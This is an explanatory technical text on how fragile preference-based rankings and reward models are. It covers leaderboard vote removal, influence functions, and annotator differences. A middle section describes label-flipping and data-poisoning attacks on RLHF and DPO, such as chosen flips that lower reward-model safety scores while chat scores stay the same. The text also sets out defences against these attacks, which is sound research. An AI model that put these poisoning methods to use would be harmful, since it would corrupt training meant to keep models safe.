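The second factor, $c^\top H^{-1}x_n$, depends on the comparison graph. In the electrical analogy, it is the voltage difference between $i$ and $j$ when one unit of current enters at the first compared item and leaves at the second. Judgements of a bottleneck pair therefore have a large effect. In the earlier plan with two groups of five equally good answers joined by one pair, removing one of the 43 judgements of that pair changes every gap between answers in different groups by about 0.05. Removing a judgement within a group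 has no effect on the gap between the two answers that join the groups.

In a well-connected graph, an upset moves the losing favourite's reward by roughly the upset's surprise divided by the favourite's total conductance, whoever the opponent was. A direct vote between the two leaders moves both of their rewards, but its surprise is only about 0.5. If the leaders have equally many votes, removing an upset has a similar effect to removing a direct vote. If one leader has only a quarter of the other's conductance, removing one of its upset losses has about 1.6 times the effect of removing a direct vote. Upsets against low-ranked opponents are therefore good candidates for removal when the leaders' vote counts are unequal.

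### Leaderboards of language models

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen et al., 2025) applies this method to leaderboards that rank language models by Bradley–Terry scores. On Chatbot Arena, removing 2 of 57,477 votes (0.003%) is enough to swap the top two models. Both are preview versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 that newer models have since overtaken, so the result matters mainly as a test of the ranking method.

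In both votes, a leading model lost to a much weaker one. One user asked how to write Python code that others could install, and the other asked for C++ projects to put on a CV. GPT-5.1, which Huang and colleagues used as a judge, rated the losing answer clearly better both times. The votes may have been careless, or the users may have had unusual tastes. But a Bradley–Terry fit ignores the text of the answers, so removing any other losses by the same model to the same opponents would have had the same effect.

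The table shows how many comparisons Huang and colleagues needed to remove from each dataset to change which model ranked first. Vision Arena covers questions about images, WebDev Arena covers web development, and Search Arena covers models that search the web. MT-bench compares only six models on 80 carefully written questions, and most of its human annotators were graduate students.

| Dataset | Votes or games | Removals | Share removed | Removals for bootstrap ranking |
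|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human judges | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% | 29 |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% | – |
| Chatbot Arena, model judges | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% | 75 |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 0.094% | 125 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% | 160 |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% | 25 |
| MT-bench, model judges | 2,400 | 40 | 1.67% | 40 |
| ATP tennis | 278 | 6 | 2.16% | – |
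| MT-bench, human judges | 3,355 | 92 | 2.74% | 92 |

The last column accounts for uncertainty with the bootstrap, which refits the scores to many random resamples of the votes to give an interval for each model. A model ranks below another only if its whole interval lies below the other's, so several models can share first place. The ranking counts as changed if removing votes adds a model to that group or takes one out. On Chatbot Arena, this change requires removing 29 votes instead of 2, which is still only 0.05% of the votes. Search Arena needs fewer removals than before, probably because moving one model into or out of a shared first place is easier than making two models swap.

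Oyarhoseini and colleagues set a stricter condition. The lower of two models adjacent in the ranking must overtake the higher by enough that their intervals no longer overlap. Across their seven datasets, this took about 13 times as many changes as a simple swap.

Rankings from human votes were not consistently more or less fragile than rankings from model judges. On Chatbot Arena, changing first place required removing only 2 human votes, compared with 9 votes from model judges, but changing the top three required removing 29 human votes, compared with 24 from model judges. On MT-bench, the rankings from model judges were more fragile at every cutoff Huang and colleagues tried.

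### Near-ties and real leads

One objection to the Chatbot Arena result is that the top two models were practically tied. In another experiment, which supports this objection, Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of the votes, repeated this 100 times, and found the same model in first place 77 times. Randomly removing 1% of the data typically moves a gap by about a tenth of its standard error, so a reversal in 23% of runs suggests that the lead was only about 0.07 standard errors. A's lead over B in the example with C is equally small. A lead this small is almost no evidence that the first model is better, so the two-vote swap mostly reveals a tie that a list of ranks doesn't show.

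Larger leads were only slightly harder to overturn. When Huang and colleagues left out all votes involving the second-placed model, removing 38 more votes reversed the order of the new top two. When they left out all votes involving the second- to fifth-placed models, it took 63 removals, or about 0.1% of the original votes.

Even a statistically significant lead can depend on a small share of the votes. The table gives three cases in which annotators compare A and B directly.

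| A's wins | Total votes | A's lead in standard errors | Removals that reverse the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,100 | 10,000 | 2 | 201 (2%) |
| 501,000 | 1,000,000 | 2 | 2,001 (0.2%) |
| 510,000 | 1,000,000 | 20 | 20,001 (2%) |

When the win rate is 51%, changing the ranking requires removing 2% of the votes, whether there are ten thousand votes or a million. More votes shrink the standard error but do not make the ranking more robust to removing a fixed share of them. Broderick and colleagues show that this holds generally, even when the statistical model is exactly right.

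The percentages in the table are also hard to compare because the datasets differ in size. For a lead of a given number of standard errors, the share of votes that must be removed to change the ranking is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of votes. Chatbot Arena has 17 times as many votes as the human-judged MT-bench, so size alone would account for roughly a fourfold difference in share, but the actual difference is almost 800-fold. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more robust because of its expert annotators and carefully designed questions, but a wider gap between its top two models could also explain much of the difference.

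Azar, Feldman and Nadler (2025) prove in *Robustness of OLS to sample removals* that removing any small share of the data barely changes the coefficients of an ordinary linear regression, provided the data points are independent, have no extreme values and are well-conditioned. They also re-examined two economic datasets that others had found fragile. The influential points in one had extreme outcomes, and those in the other came from a few countries and years. The theorem is compatible with the earlier findings because a coefficient that barely moves can still change sign if it starts close enough to zero, as happens when two nearly tied models swap places.

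A single vote can't be an extreme outlier, because its surprise never exceeds 1. If the theorem carries over to Bradley–Terry models, a large gap that reverses when a handful of votes are removed would suggest a bottleneck in the comparison graph or votes that are not independent, such as many from the same user.

### Worst cases and ordinary losses

Losing votes at random is much less likely to change a ranking than removing the worst-case votes. In the example with C, only about 1 in 400 pairs of votes would reverse the order if removed. In the eight datasets other than the human votes from Chatbot Arena, randomly removing 1% of the data never changed first place in 100 trials. The ranking as a whole is also much more stable than first place. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed 30 Chatbot Arena votes chosen to disturb the order of all 64 models as much as possible, only about 6 of the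 2,016 pairs of models reversed.

Real losses of data can fall between these extremes. For instance, when a leaderboard retires a model, it may delete all of that model's votes. Oyarhoseini and colleagues deleted the most influential model from the Chatbot Arena data, which removed 6.2% of the votes. Of the remaining models, 28 changed rank, some by as many as ten places.

The search method can miss fragile cases. Several votes may have a large joint effect even though none looks important alone, so failing to find a small set doesn't prove that a ranking is robust. Huang and colleagues confirmed the reversals they report by refitting the model for all nine datasets, but their counts are upper limits because a smaller set might exist. On Chatbot Arena, they needed to remove 2 votes, while Oyarhoseini and colleagues, using a similar search, needed to remove 5. On WebDev Arena, the counts were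 18 and 179.

Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, studied careless votes rather than missing ones. They replaced 10% of the same Chatbot Arena votes, about 5,700, with random ones and tracked three models. One rose from 39th to 34th place, one fell from 36th to 41st, and the third stayed 21st. The three models together appear in under 10% of the data, so their scores were already imprecise. Random votes pull all win rates towards 50% without favouring any model, which is consistent with the models moving in different directions. When the replacement votes deliberately favoured one of the models, that model always rose by at least four places.

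### From leaderboards to reward networks

The influence formula also applies to a reward network if $x_n$ is replaced by the gradient of the reward gap with respect to the network's parameters. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) used an approximate version on a reward model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15,000 comparisons. They estimated how each comparison affected the model's loss on a small trusted set. They flagged 100 comparisons that appeared harmful in a widely used dataset, and human annotators judged 47 of them mislabelled.

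The estimates are less reliable for neural networks than for leaderboards. The leverages of all comparisons add up to the number of free parameters, so the average leverage for a leaderboard of 64 models and 57,477 votes is 0.1%. For a linear reward with 2,000 features and 10,000 comparisons, the average is 20% if a finite best fit exists. Removing a typical comparison then has about 1.25 times the effect that the uncorrected formula predicts. A neural network has far more parameters, and its training may not end at a best fit.

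For a network, $H$ is also too large to invert exactly and may have eigenvalues near zero. Researchers therefore add a small constant, called damping, to its diagonal. Suppose an eigenvalue is 0.0001 and the damping is 0.01. The true inverse would multiply by 10,000 in that direction, but the damped inverse multiplies by only about 99. The estimate therefore understates how far the best fit can move in the directions that the comparisons determine worst. Actual training may not move far in those directions either, especially if it stops early, so the only way to find out how far the network would move is to retrain it.

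Retraining is a noisy test, however, because a network's result also depends on its random starting point and the order of its data. *LoRIF* (2026), a paper on tracing model behaviour to training data, measured the effect of removing each of 50 examples separately from a small language model's training data. To average out the randomness, it repeated the full run and the 50 removal runs with 50 random seeds, for a total of 2,550 runs. Testing a removal on a Bradley–Terry leaderboard takes only one refit, because the best fit is unique.

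Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, did retrain a reward model after removals. They fitted a model with 1 billion parameters to about 8,500 comparisons of short summaries. Removing the 10% that influence functions estimated to be most harmful raised accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points, which is no more than the sampling error on their 1,000 test comparisons. Removing the 30% estimated to be most helpful reduced accuracy to about 56%. They also used a simpler measure, which compares gradients and ignores $H$, to select a different 30%, and removing those comparisons reduced accuracy to chance. So the influence estimates had failed to identify a more damaging set, as can also happen on leaderboards.

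As a share of the data, these removals are thousands of times larger than the removal of two votes from Chatbot Arena, but the outcomes are not comparable. Average accuracy can stay the same while individual reward gaps change sign. When the top two models on a leaderboard have nearly equal rewards, a sign change in the gap between them changes which one is first, but it has little effect on reinforcement learning, which responds to the size of the gap.

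Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, reweighted comparisons instead of removing them. They trained reward models on 155,577 Arena comparisons, adjusting the weights to reduce the loss on a small set of science, mathematics and coding comparisons. The loss on new comparisons of that kind was 15% lower than with equal weights. Selecting comparisons by influence did worse. When this method kept only a small share of the data, it disproportionately selected comparisons in which annotators had preferred the longer answer, and the loss rose sharply.

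In another experiment, Driss and colleagues ranked chatbots by the average reward of their answers and chose the weights on the training comparisons to make this ranking match the one from human votes. For chatbots left out of training, the median rank correlation rose from 0.83 with equal weights to 0.95 with the chosen weights. Both versions used the same comparisons and the same Bradley–Terry loss, so a reward network's ranking can depend noticeably on how much each comparison counts. But the method can adjust every weight at once, which is a much larger change than removing a handful of comparisons.

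## How far can flipped or poisoned labels move the reward?

Flipping a comparison's label turns the comparison into evidence for the other answer, while removing it only discards evidence. Careless annotators flip labels more or less at random, so many of the effects cancel, but an adversary can do more damage by selecting flips that all push the reward the same way.

### Random flips

Suppose annotators prefer A to B with probability $p$, and each label has a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong. The data show A as the winner if A won and the label is right, or if A lost and the label is wrong. The recorded win rate is therefore

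$$q = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p .$$

Subtracting one half gives $q-\tfrac12 = (1-2\varepsilon)(p-\tfrac12)$. If $\varepsilon$ is below one half, the same option keeps the majority, but by a smaller margin. With $p=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the recorded rate is 0.82, and the inferred reward gap falls from 2.20 to 1.52.

Random flips shrink large gaps the most, as the careless clicks described earlier do. With 10% random flips, no recorded win rate can exceed 90% on average, so the gap inferred from a direct comparison can't settle above 2.20. Because large gaps shrink more, random flips can reverse the order of two answers that nobody compared directly. Suppose A's reward is 4.4 above C's and B's is 4.0 above C's. Annotators compared A with C directly, but they compared B and C only with a middling answer D, 2.0 below B and 2.0 above C. After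 10% random flips, the 4.4 gap shrinks to 2.1 and each 2.0 gap shrinks to 1.4, which puts B 0.7 ahead of A instead of 0.4 behind.

A developer who knows $\varepsilon$ can undo the shrinkage by computing $p = (q-\varepsilon)/(1-2\varepsilon)$. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) introduced the equivalent correction for training a language model. Let $\ell$ be the usual loss on a comparison as recorded, and $\ell'$ the loss with winner and loser swapped. The corrected loss, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents it, is

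$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell - \varepsilon\,\ell'}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

To see why it works, let $a$ be the loss under the true label and $b$ the loss under the wrong one. The numerator is $(1-\varepsilon)a-\varepsilon b$ when the label is correct, which has probability $1-\varepsilon$, and $(1-\varepsilon)b-\varepsilon a$ when it is flipped, which has probability $\varepsilon$. Its average is $(1-2\varepsilon)\,a$, so dividing by $1-2\varepsilon$ gives the loss on clean data.

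The division also magnifies sampling error. With 100 comparisons, $p=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the corrected gap has a standard error of 0.53, compared with 0.33 if no labels were flipped. Getting back to 0.33 takes 2.6 times as many comparisons. At $\varepsilon=0.4$ it takes 68 times as many, and at $\varepsilon=0.5$ the labels carry no information.

The correction is also sensitive to the assumed error rate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts most real annotation noise between 5% and 20%. If the recorded win rate is 82%, correcting for a 5% error rate gives a true preference of 86%, while correcting for 20% gives 103%, which no reward can produce. If a developer assumes 10% noise when there is none, the correction turns a true preference of 90% into 100%, which requires an infinite reward gap.

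### What one flip does to the loss

For chosen flips, it helps to look at the gradient of the loss, which tells the fitting program which way to move the parameters. Take a reward that is a weighted sum of fixed features, with weights $\theta$, and let $z$ be the winner's features minus the loser's. The loss on this comparison is $-\log\sigma(\theta^\top z)$, and its gradient is $-\sigma(-\theta^\top z)\,z$. Flipping the label replaces $z$ by $-z$, so the gradient becomes $\sigma(\theta^\top z)\,z$. The change is

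$$\sigma(\theta^\top z)\,z + \sigma(-\theta^\top z)\,z = z,$$

because $\sigma(t)+\sigma(-t)=1$. If the model gives the recorded winner a 90% chance, the gradient goes from $-0.1z$ to $0.9z$. If it gives the winner a 50% chance, the gradient goes from $-0.5z$ to $0.5z$. Either way the difference is $z$, whereas the effect of removing a comparison depends on how surprising its result was.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, prove this identity for direct preference optimization (DPO) with log-linear policies. In such a policy, the probability of an answer is proportional to $e^{\theta^\top\psi}$, where $\psi$ is a fixed list of the answer's features. The shift is then $\beta z$, where $\beta$ is the DPO parameter. In a neural network, the features change during training, so the shift depends on the current parameters and the identity is only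 a local approximation.

The identity also explains why random flips are relatively mild. When all rewards are equal, the clean gradient of a linear reward model is $-\tfrac12\sum z$, summed over all comparisons. Random flips add $\varepsilon\sum z$ on average, which shortens the gradient without changing its direction, while deliberately chosen flips can change the direction.

### Two bounds on chosen flips

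Suppose every answer's feature list has length at most 1. A feature difference then has length at most 2, and $k$ flips shift the gradient by at most $2\beta k$. At the clean best fit $\hat\theta$, the gradient used to be zero, so after the flips it is at most $2\beta k$ long. If the loss, summed over all comparisons, has a curvature of at least $m$ in every direction, its gradient grows by at least $m$ per unit of distance from the new best fit. The new best fit must therefore satisfy

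$$\|\theta_{\text{new}}-\hat\theta\| \le \frac{2\beta k}{m}.$$

Now take an attacker who wants to make some particular $\theta^\dagger$ the best fit. Let $g$ be the gradient of the clean loss at $\theta^\dagger$, which measures how strongly the honest data pull away from the target. The shifts have to cancel $g$, and each has length at most $2\beta$, so

$$k \ge \frac{\|g\|}{2\beta}.$$

For a linear reward model, both bounds hold with $\beta=1$.

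This calculation is exact for a single pair. If A has beaten B in 90 of 100 comparisons, the slope of the log-likelihood at a gap of zero is $90-50=40$. Each flip changes the slope by 1, so an attacker needs 40 flips to bring the gap to zero. Lowering the gap from 2.20 to 1.52 takes 8 chosen flips or about 10 random ones, since one of the ten typically turns a loss into a win. An attacker gains more when comparisons share features and many small shifts add up.

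The curvature $m$ is small in the same poorly determined directions that magnify sampling error. In the earlier example with 1,000 comparisons, where thoroughness and length nearly always rose together, the curvature is about 495 in the direction where both weights rise and 5 in the direction where one rises and the other falls. If feature differences have length at most 2, one flip can move the weights by at most about 0.004 in the first direction and 0.4 in the second. Doubling the dataset with the same mix of comparisons doubles $m$, so the bound depends on the fraction of labels flipped. In a direction that the data leave undetermined, $m$ is zero and the bound is infinite, unless a ridge penalty adds curvature.

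A lower bound on the number of flips is a robustness certificate, because it proves that no smaller set of flips can produce the target. The bound $\|g\|/(2\beta)$ is often too low, since it allows for all the shifts pointing the same way. Yang and colleagues improve it by taking angles into account. Let $B$ be the length of the longest shift and $\mu$ the largest absolute cosine between any two shifts. The squared length of a sum of $K$ shifts contains $K$ squared lengths and $K(K-1)$ cross terms, so no $K$ flips can produce the target if

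$$\|g\|^2 > B^2\big(K + \mu K(K-1)\big).$$

If $\|g\|$ is ten times $B$, an attacker needs at least 10 flips when $\mu=1$ and at least 100 when all shifts are perpendicular. In two sets of 401 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), the dataset of Reddit votes, $\mu$ was 0.81 and 0.26. With the same $\|g\|$, an attacker would need at least 12 and 19 flips, respectively.

Such a certificate rules out only one exact target at a time. To rule out every result within a distance $\delta$ of that target, one must first subtract $\delta$ times the largest curvature from $\|g\|$. If the inequality fails, an attack may or may not exist, and determining which is computationally hard in general.

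In their experiments on SHP, Yang and colleagues flipped randomly selected labels, took the resulting policy as the target, and checked whether their search methods could find those labels. In one test with 50 comparisons, both methods found all seven flipped labels. The policy trained on the altered data was at a distance of 0.224 from the policy trained on the original labels, on a scale where 2 means no overlap. So flipping 14% of the labels moved about 11% of the probability to other answers.

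In other runs, the policy trained on the recovered flips was only 0.012 away from the target policy. This is weaker evidence of a precise attack than it seems, because the distance barely changed when the search failed to find the right labels. Every target came from random flips, so the experiment doesn't show how many flips a harmful target would take.

### The cheapest way to reach a given reward

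In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) consider a malicious annotator who can change labels but not answers. With $N$ comparisons and $n$ fixed features, the best-fitting reward depends on the labels only through $n$ weighted sums. Many sets of flips therefore lead to the same reward, and some use more flips than necessary. For example, if two flips shift these sums by exactly opposite amounts, leaving both out gives the same reward.

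Kusaka and colleagues show that finding the cheapest set is a convex optimization problem, provided the annotator can adjust the probability of each label continuously and the developer minimizes the expected loss. Let $\delta$ list the changes in label probabilities under some attack, and let $P\delta$ be the part of $\delta$ that affects the $n$ sums. Any attack that leads to the same reward must flip at least

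$$\frac{\|P\delta\|_2^2}{\max_i |(P\delta)_i|}$$

labels. In tests on synthetic data, the true minimum was between this bound and the total size of $P\delta$, which was three to four times as large. Substantial savings appeared once there were about five times as many comparisons as features.

They also prove that adding features never lets an attacker reach a given target reward with fewer flips, and conclude that models with more features are more robust to flips. This is compatible with the bound based on $m$ because the two results concern different goals. Extra features give an attacker more sums to match in order to produce one specific reward. But they also usually create poorly determined directions in which a flip moves the reward further, so it may be easier to move the reward somewhere. If the features change during training, the theory guarantees much less. In the worst case,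 an attacker has to match only one sum, although the best fit may then not be unique, and training may end at one other than the attacker's target.

### Adding comparisons instead of flipping them

Someone who can only add comparisons needs more of them than someone who can flip existing labels. If A leads B by 90 to 10, a tie takes 40 flips or 80 added losses for A. Reversing the ratio to 10 to 90 takes 80 flips, or 800 added losses because A's 90 original wins stay in the data. With ten times as many comparisons split the same way, each of these numbers would be ten times as large.

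Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) establish this proportional growth for RLHF and DPO in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*. Their attacker knows the learning problem completely and can construct a pair of answers with any feature difference $z$. But at the target $\theta^\dagger$, each added comparison has a pull along $\theta^\dagger$ of at most 0.28. The pull is $x/(1+e^x)$, where $x=z^\top\theta^\dagger$. If $x$ is large, the target reward already gives the result a probability near 1, so the comparison adds almost nothing. The opposing pull of the honest data grows with the number of honest comparisons.

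Proportional growth is only partly reassuring because the proportion may be small. Only comparisons that contradict the target counteract the attack, and a narrow target may have few of them. Nika and colleagues also compare RLHF and DPO under attack. Their results suggest that the further the target policy is from the starting policy, the more DPO tends to stay near the starting policy compared with RLHF.

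### Measured effects on trained models

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured how flipped labels affect neural reward models. They flipped some of the labels in a set of about 102,000 comparisons, mostly about safety, and then trained Llama-3.2 models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on the altered set. The flips were either random or chosen to weaken the models' judgement of safety. The table gives the models' scores on the safety part of RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model ranks the better of two answers higher.

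| Labels flipped | 1B, random | 1B, chosen | 3B, random | 3B, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 92.3 | 94.9 | 94.9 |
| 0.5% | 93.2 | 83.1 | 94.7 | 86.9 |
| 1% | 91.9 | 79.7 | 94.5 | 84.2 |
| 2.5% | 92.0 | 78.1 | 93.9 | 82.2 |
| 5% | 92.8 | 71.8 | 93.9 | 75.1 |

Random flips hardly changed the safety score, as one would expect if they shrink reward gaps without reversing them. Flipping a chosen 0.5% of the labels, about 500, lowered the smaller model's score by 9 points. Ten times as many chosen flips roughly doubled the drop, to about 20 points.

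The chosen flips left the score on ordinary chat within about 2 points of its original value or slightly better, so a developer who looked only at chat would not have noticed them. Random flips at the 5% level lowered the chat score by about 5 points. Perhaps the safety data determine the rewards of ordinary chat answers less well, which would make those rewards easier to disturb.

Kusaka and colleagues measured the effect on language models trained with DPO. They first flipped 5% of the labels in two datasets, using an attack from *RLHFPoison* (2023) that makes models write longer answers. They then applied their optimization to reduce the number of flips. The table shows how much longer the answers were than those of a model trained on the original labels.

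| Dataset and model | Increase with 5% flipped | Increase after reduction | Flips saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 44% | 40% | 13% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-7b | 29% | 29% | 11% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-13b | 25% | 37% | 8% |
| HH-RLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 55% | 27% | 30% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-7b | 108% | 87% | 30% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-13b | 163% | 127% | 20% |

The savings in flips were larger on HH-RLHF, which has more than twice as many comparisons, but they weakened the effect. For Phi-3.5-mini, using 30% fewer flips halved it. On a third dataset, which had fewer comparisons than the models had features, the optimization did not reduce the number of flips.

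Older experiments are now mostly of historical interest. *RLHFPoison* tested models with at most 13 billion parameters and found that a reward model with better safety accuracy did not reliably produce a safer language model. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) studied added comparisons instead of flipped labels and found them hard to detect. Fine-tuning the language model and training the reward model on separate data made the attack less effective.

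### Defences that limit the shift

A well-fitted model should assign very low probability to a wrong label, so the ordinary loss gives that label nearly full weight. One might instead want a flipped label's influence to fade to zero as the reward of the wrongly rejected answer grows. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) uses this as its criterion of robustness and proves that Dr. DPO, a variant of DPO designed for noisy data, does not meet it.

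A more drastic approach is to leave out the most surprising comparisons. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Nika and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an attacker inspects the data and alters up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the records in any way, whether labels or answers. To fit the reward model, the method maximizes the likelihood over both the weights and the choice of which $1-\varepsilon$ of the comparisons to keep. Solving this exactly is hard, so the algorithm alternates between fitting the weights and dropping the comparisons that are least likely under the current fit. Before this, it filters out records with suspicious features, because dropping unlikely labels doesn't protect against altered answers.

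Mandal and colleagues bound how much less true reward the final policy earns than a good policy. The bound depends on how well the data cover the feature space. Uniform coverage means the compared items differ substantially in every direction. The two weaker assumptions require coverage only in the directions relevant to a good policy. The table omits all constants and assumes a very large number of comparisons.

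| Coverage | Bound grows like | Value at $\varepsilon$ = 1% | Value at $\varepsilon$ = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | $\varepsilon\,e^{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}$ | 0.09 | 0.002 |
| Bounded generalized coverage ratio | $\sqrt\varepsilon$ | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Finite relative condition number | $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ | 0.32 | 0.10 |

Collecting more data does not reduce these values if the corrupted fraction stays the same. Under the weakest guarantee, corruption must fall sixteenfold to halve the bound. The values also omit constants, one of which grows exponentially with the size of the features under uniform coverage, because the logistic curve is nearly flat at large reward gaps. The theory also assumes that rewards and the effects of actions are linear in known features, and Mandal and colleagues tested it only in a simulated grid world.

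The gradient identity suggests another defence. The size of the shift that a flip would cause, $\beta\|z\|$, is the same whichever answer won, so a developer can calculate it without knowing which labels are wrong. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, propose removing the $K$ comparisons with the largest potential shifts, where $K$ is an upper limit on the number of flips, or giving them less weight. Let $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots$ be the potential shifts in order of size. With $N$ comparisons, they prove that the average gradient after attack and trimming differs from the clean one by at most

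$$\frac{K s_{K+1} + \sum_{j=1}^{K} s_j}{N} + \frac{K s_{K+1}}{N-K}.$$

The first fraction measures the effect of discarding honest data, and the second measures the effect of flipped labels among the remaining comparisons. Dividing the total by the curvature of the average loss gives a bound on how far the parameters move, provided that training stays where this curvature is positive.

Without any defence, $K$ flips shift the average gradient by at most $\sum_{j\le K} s_j/N$, which is always less than the bound for trimming, so this guarantee doesn't prove that trimming helps. With 30% of the labels flipped and every potential shift equal to 2, the bounds are 0.6 for ordinary DPO and 2.06 for the trimmed version. Trimming can still work better in practice if the gradients of the discarded comparisons point in much the same direction as the rest, because discarding them then introduces little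 actual error.

Yang and colleagues tested the defence on 160,000 SHP comparisons with 30% of the labels flipped, which they call a severe stress test. They measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the clean policy and each trained policy. When the attack flipped the labels with the largest potential shifts, the divergence was 0.155 for ordinary DPO, 0.064 with reduced weights and 0.018 with trimming. But trimming removes these same comparisons, so the test favours the defence. Against an attack aimed at a particular policy, the divergence was 0.118 with trimming and a ridge penalty, and 0.130 with the penalty alone.

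The defence also requires the developer to guess $K$. If the guess is too low, the guarantee no longer applies, and if it is too high, the developer discards honest data. In tests on three datasets, the versions with a ridge penalty stayed closer to the clean policy than ordinary DPO when attackers flipped 20% to 30% of the labels. With fewer flips, the defence could distort the policy more than the attack did.

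## What changes when the annotators change, or choose differently than assumed?

A reward can also change when nobody tampers with a label or makes a mistake, simply because the developer hires different people. Suppose two groups of annotators compare A with B. Members of the first group prefer A 90% of the time, and members of the second only 20%. If the first group supplies a share $s$ of the labels, A's overall win rate is

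$$0.9\,s + 0.2\,(1-s) = 0.2 + 0.7\,s .$$

When the first group provides 60% of the labels, A wins 62% of the comparisons. When its share drops to 40%, B wins 52% and gets the higher reward. The order reverses when the first group's share is $s = 3/7$, or about 43%. The inferred gap falls from 0.49 to −0.08 as the share drops from 60% to 40%. Neither value matches the gap within either group, which is 2.2 in the first and −1.4 in the second.

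The share at which the order reverses depends on whether one averages the groups' reward gaps or their choices. At a share of 40%, the average gap is $0.4 \times 2.20 - 0.6 \times 1.39 = 0.05$, so A is slightly ahead. A Bradley–Terry fit averages choices, and because the logistic curve flattens, the first group's strong preference counts for less. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025), Kobalczyk and van der Schaar cite a proof that fitting one reward to people who differ in unrecorded ways amounts to a Borda count, the ordering by average win rate described earlier. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. B then wins 70% of its comparisons and A wins 60%, so B gets the highest reward although most annotators rank A first.

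### More labels or more people

If labeling errors are independent, collecting more labels reduces the uncertainty they cause. But more labels from the same people don't average out differences between those people, because all of a person's labels reflect that person's tastes. Suppose the two groups are equally common in the population, so that A's true win rate is 55%. A developer who recruits 20 people at random will get eight or fewer from the first group about a quarter of the time. Each of those panels will rank B above A, however many labels its members supply. With 200 people, the chance that the panel ranks B above A is about 2%.

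Survey statisticians measure this loss of information with the Kish design effect, which Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply to annotators. If labels come in clusters of $n$ and two labels from the same cluster have a correlation of $\rho$, the number of labels is effectively smaller by a factor of

$$1 + (n-1)\,\rho .$$

In the example, two judgements of A and B by the same person have a correlation of 0.49. If 20 people each give 50 labels, the factor is 25, so the 1,000 labels provide about as much information as 40 labels from 40 different people. The standard error of A's win rate is then 7.9 percentage points. The usual formula, which treats all labels as independent, gives 1.6.

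Even if a panel has the right overall mixture of people, the inferred reward can be misleading when different people judge different prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of a chatbot whose users write the prompts and then judge the answers. Medical experts ask more specialized questions than other users and prefer detailed answers full of jargon. The fitted reward then favours jargon in answers to specialized questions, including those that laypeople will ask later. More data of this kind would not reveal the problem, because few laypeople judge such answers. Assigning prompts to annotators at random would avoid this confounding. Otherwise, the developer has to record the relevant trait, such as expertise, and make sure that both kinds of people judge each kind of prompt.

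### Evidence from real annotators

The cleanest test would be to have different people compare the same items, then fit the reward again. Comparing existing datasets doesn't isolate the effect of changing annotators, because the prompts and answers differ too.

In *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) kept the items fixed and added simulated workers who chose at random, always picked the same side of the screen, or deliberately gave the wrong answer. Their main dataset, FaceAge, contains 250,249 judgements by 4,091 crowdworkers about which of two people in photographs is older. An ordinary Bradley–Terry fit to the original data orders 79.0% of the pairs correctly. Its ranking became substantially less accurate when the simulated workers made up as much as 44% of the total. This experiment did measure a change in the inferred reward, but the disruptive workers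 were artificial, and age has a correct answer, unlike most preferences over chatbot replies.

Annotators can be inconsistent with themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that some labels record no genuine preference, because people answer questions they have no opinion on or form an opinion from whatever the wording brings to mind. They compared the ratings that the same person gave to two very similar items on a 100-point scale, and counted a difference of at least 15 points as an inconsistency. In PRISM, a dataset of rated chatbot conversations, 20% of 683 such pairs were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, 36% of 673 pairs were inconsistent.

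The median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56% of their pairs, but the overall rate was 20%. Annotators with many similar pairs must therefore have been much more consistent than the rest, so many of the individual rates must come from just a few pairs.

In 44 of the inconsistent PRISM cases, the prompt and answer were identical each time. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of these as cases without a real opinion, such as one person's ratings of 10, 50 and 100 for the same reply to "Hello". They classified another 14 as opinions formed on the spot, such as ratings of 87 and 54 for the same neutral answer about whether a celebrity was a good role model. These proportions apply only to the inconsistent cases, not to repeated ratings in general. In PluriHarms, 16.7% of the ratings of prompts with equivalent meanings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request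 for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded version.

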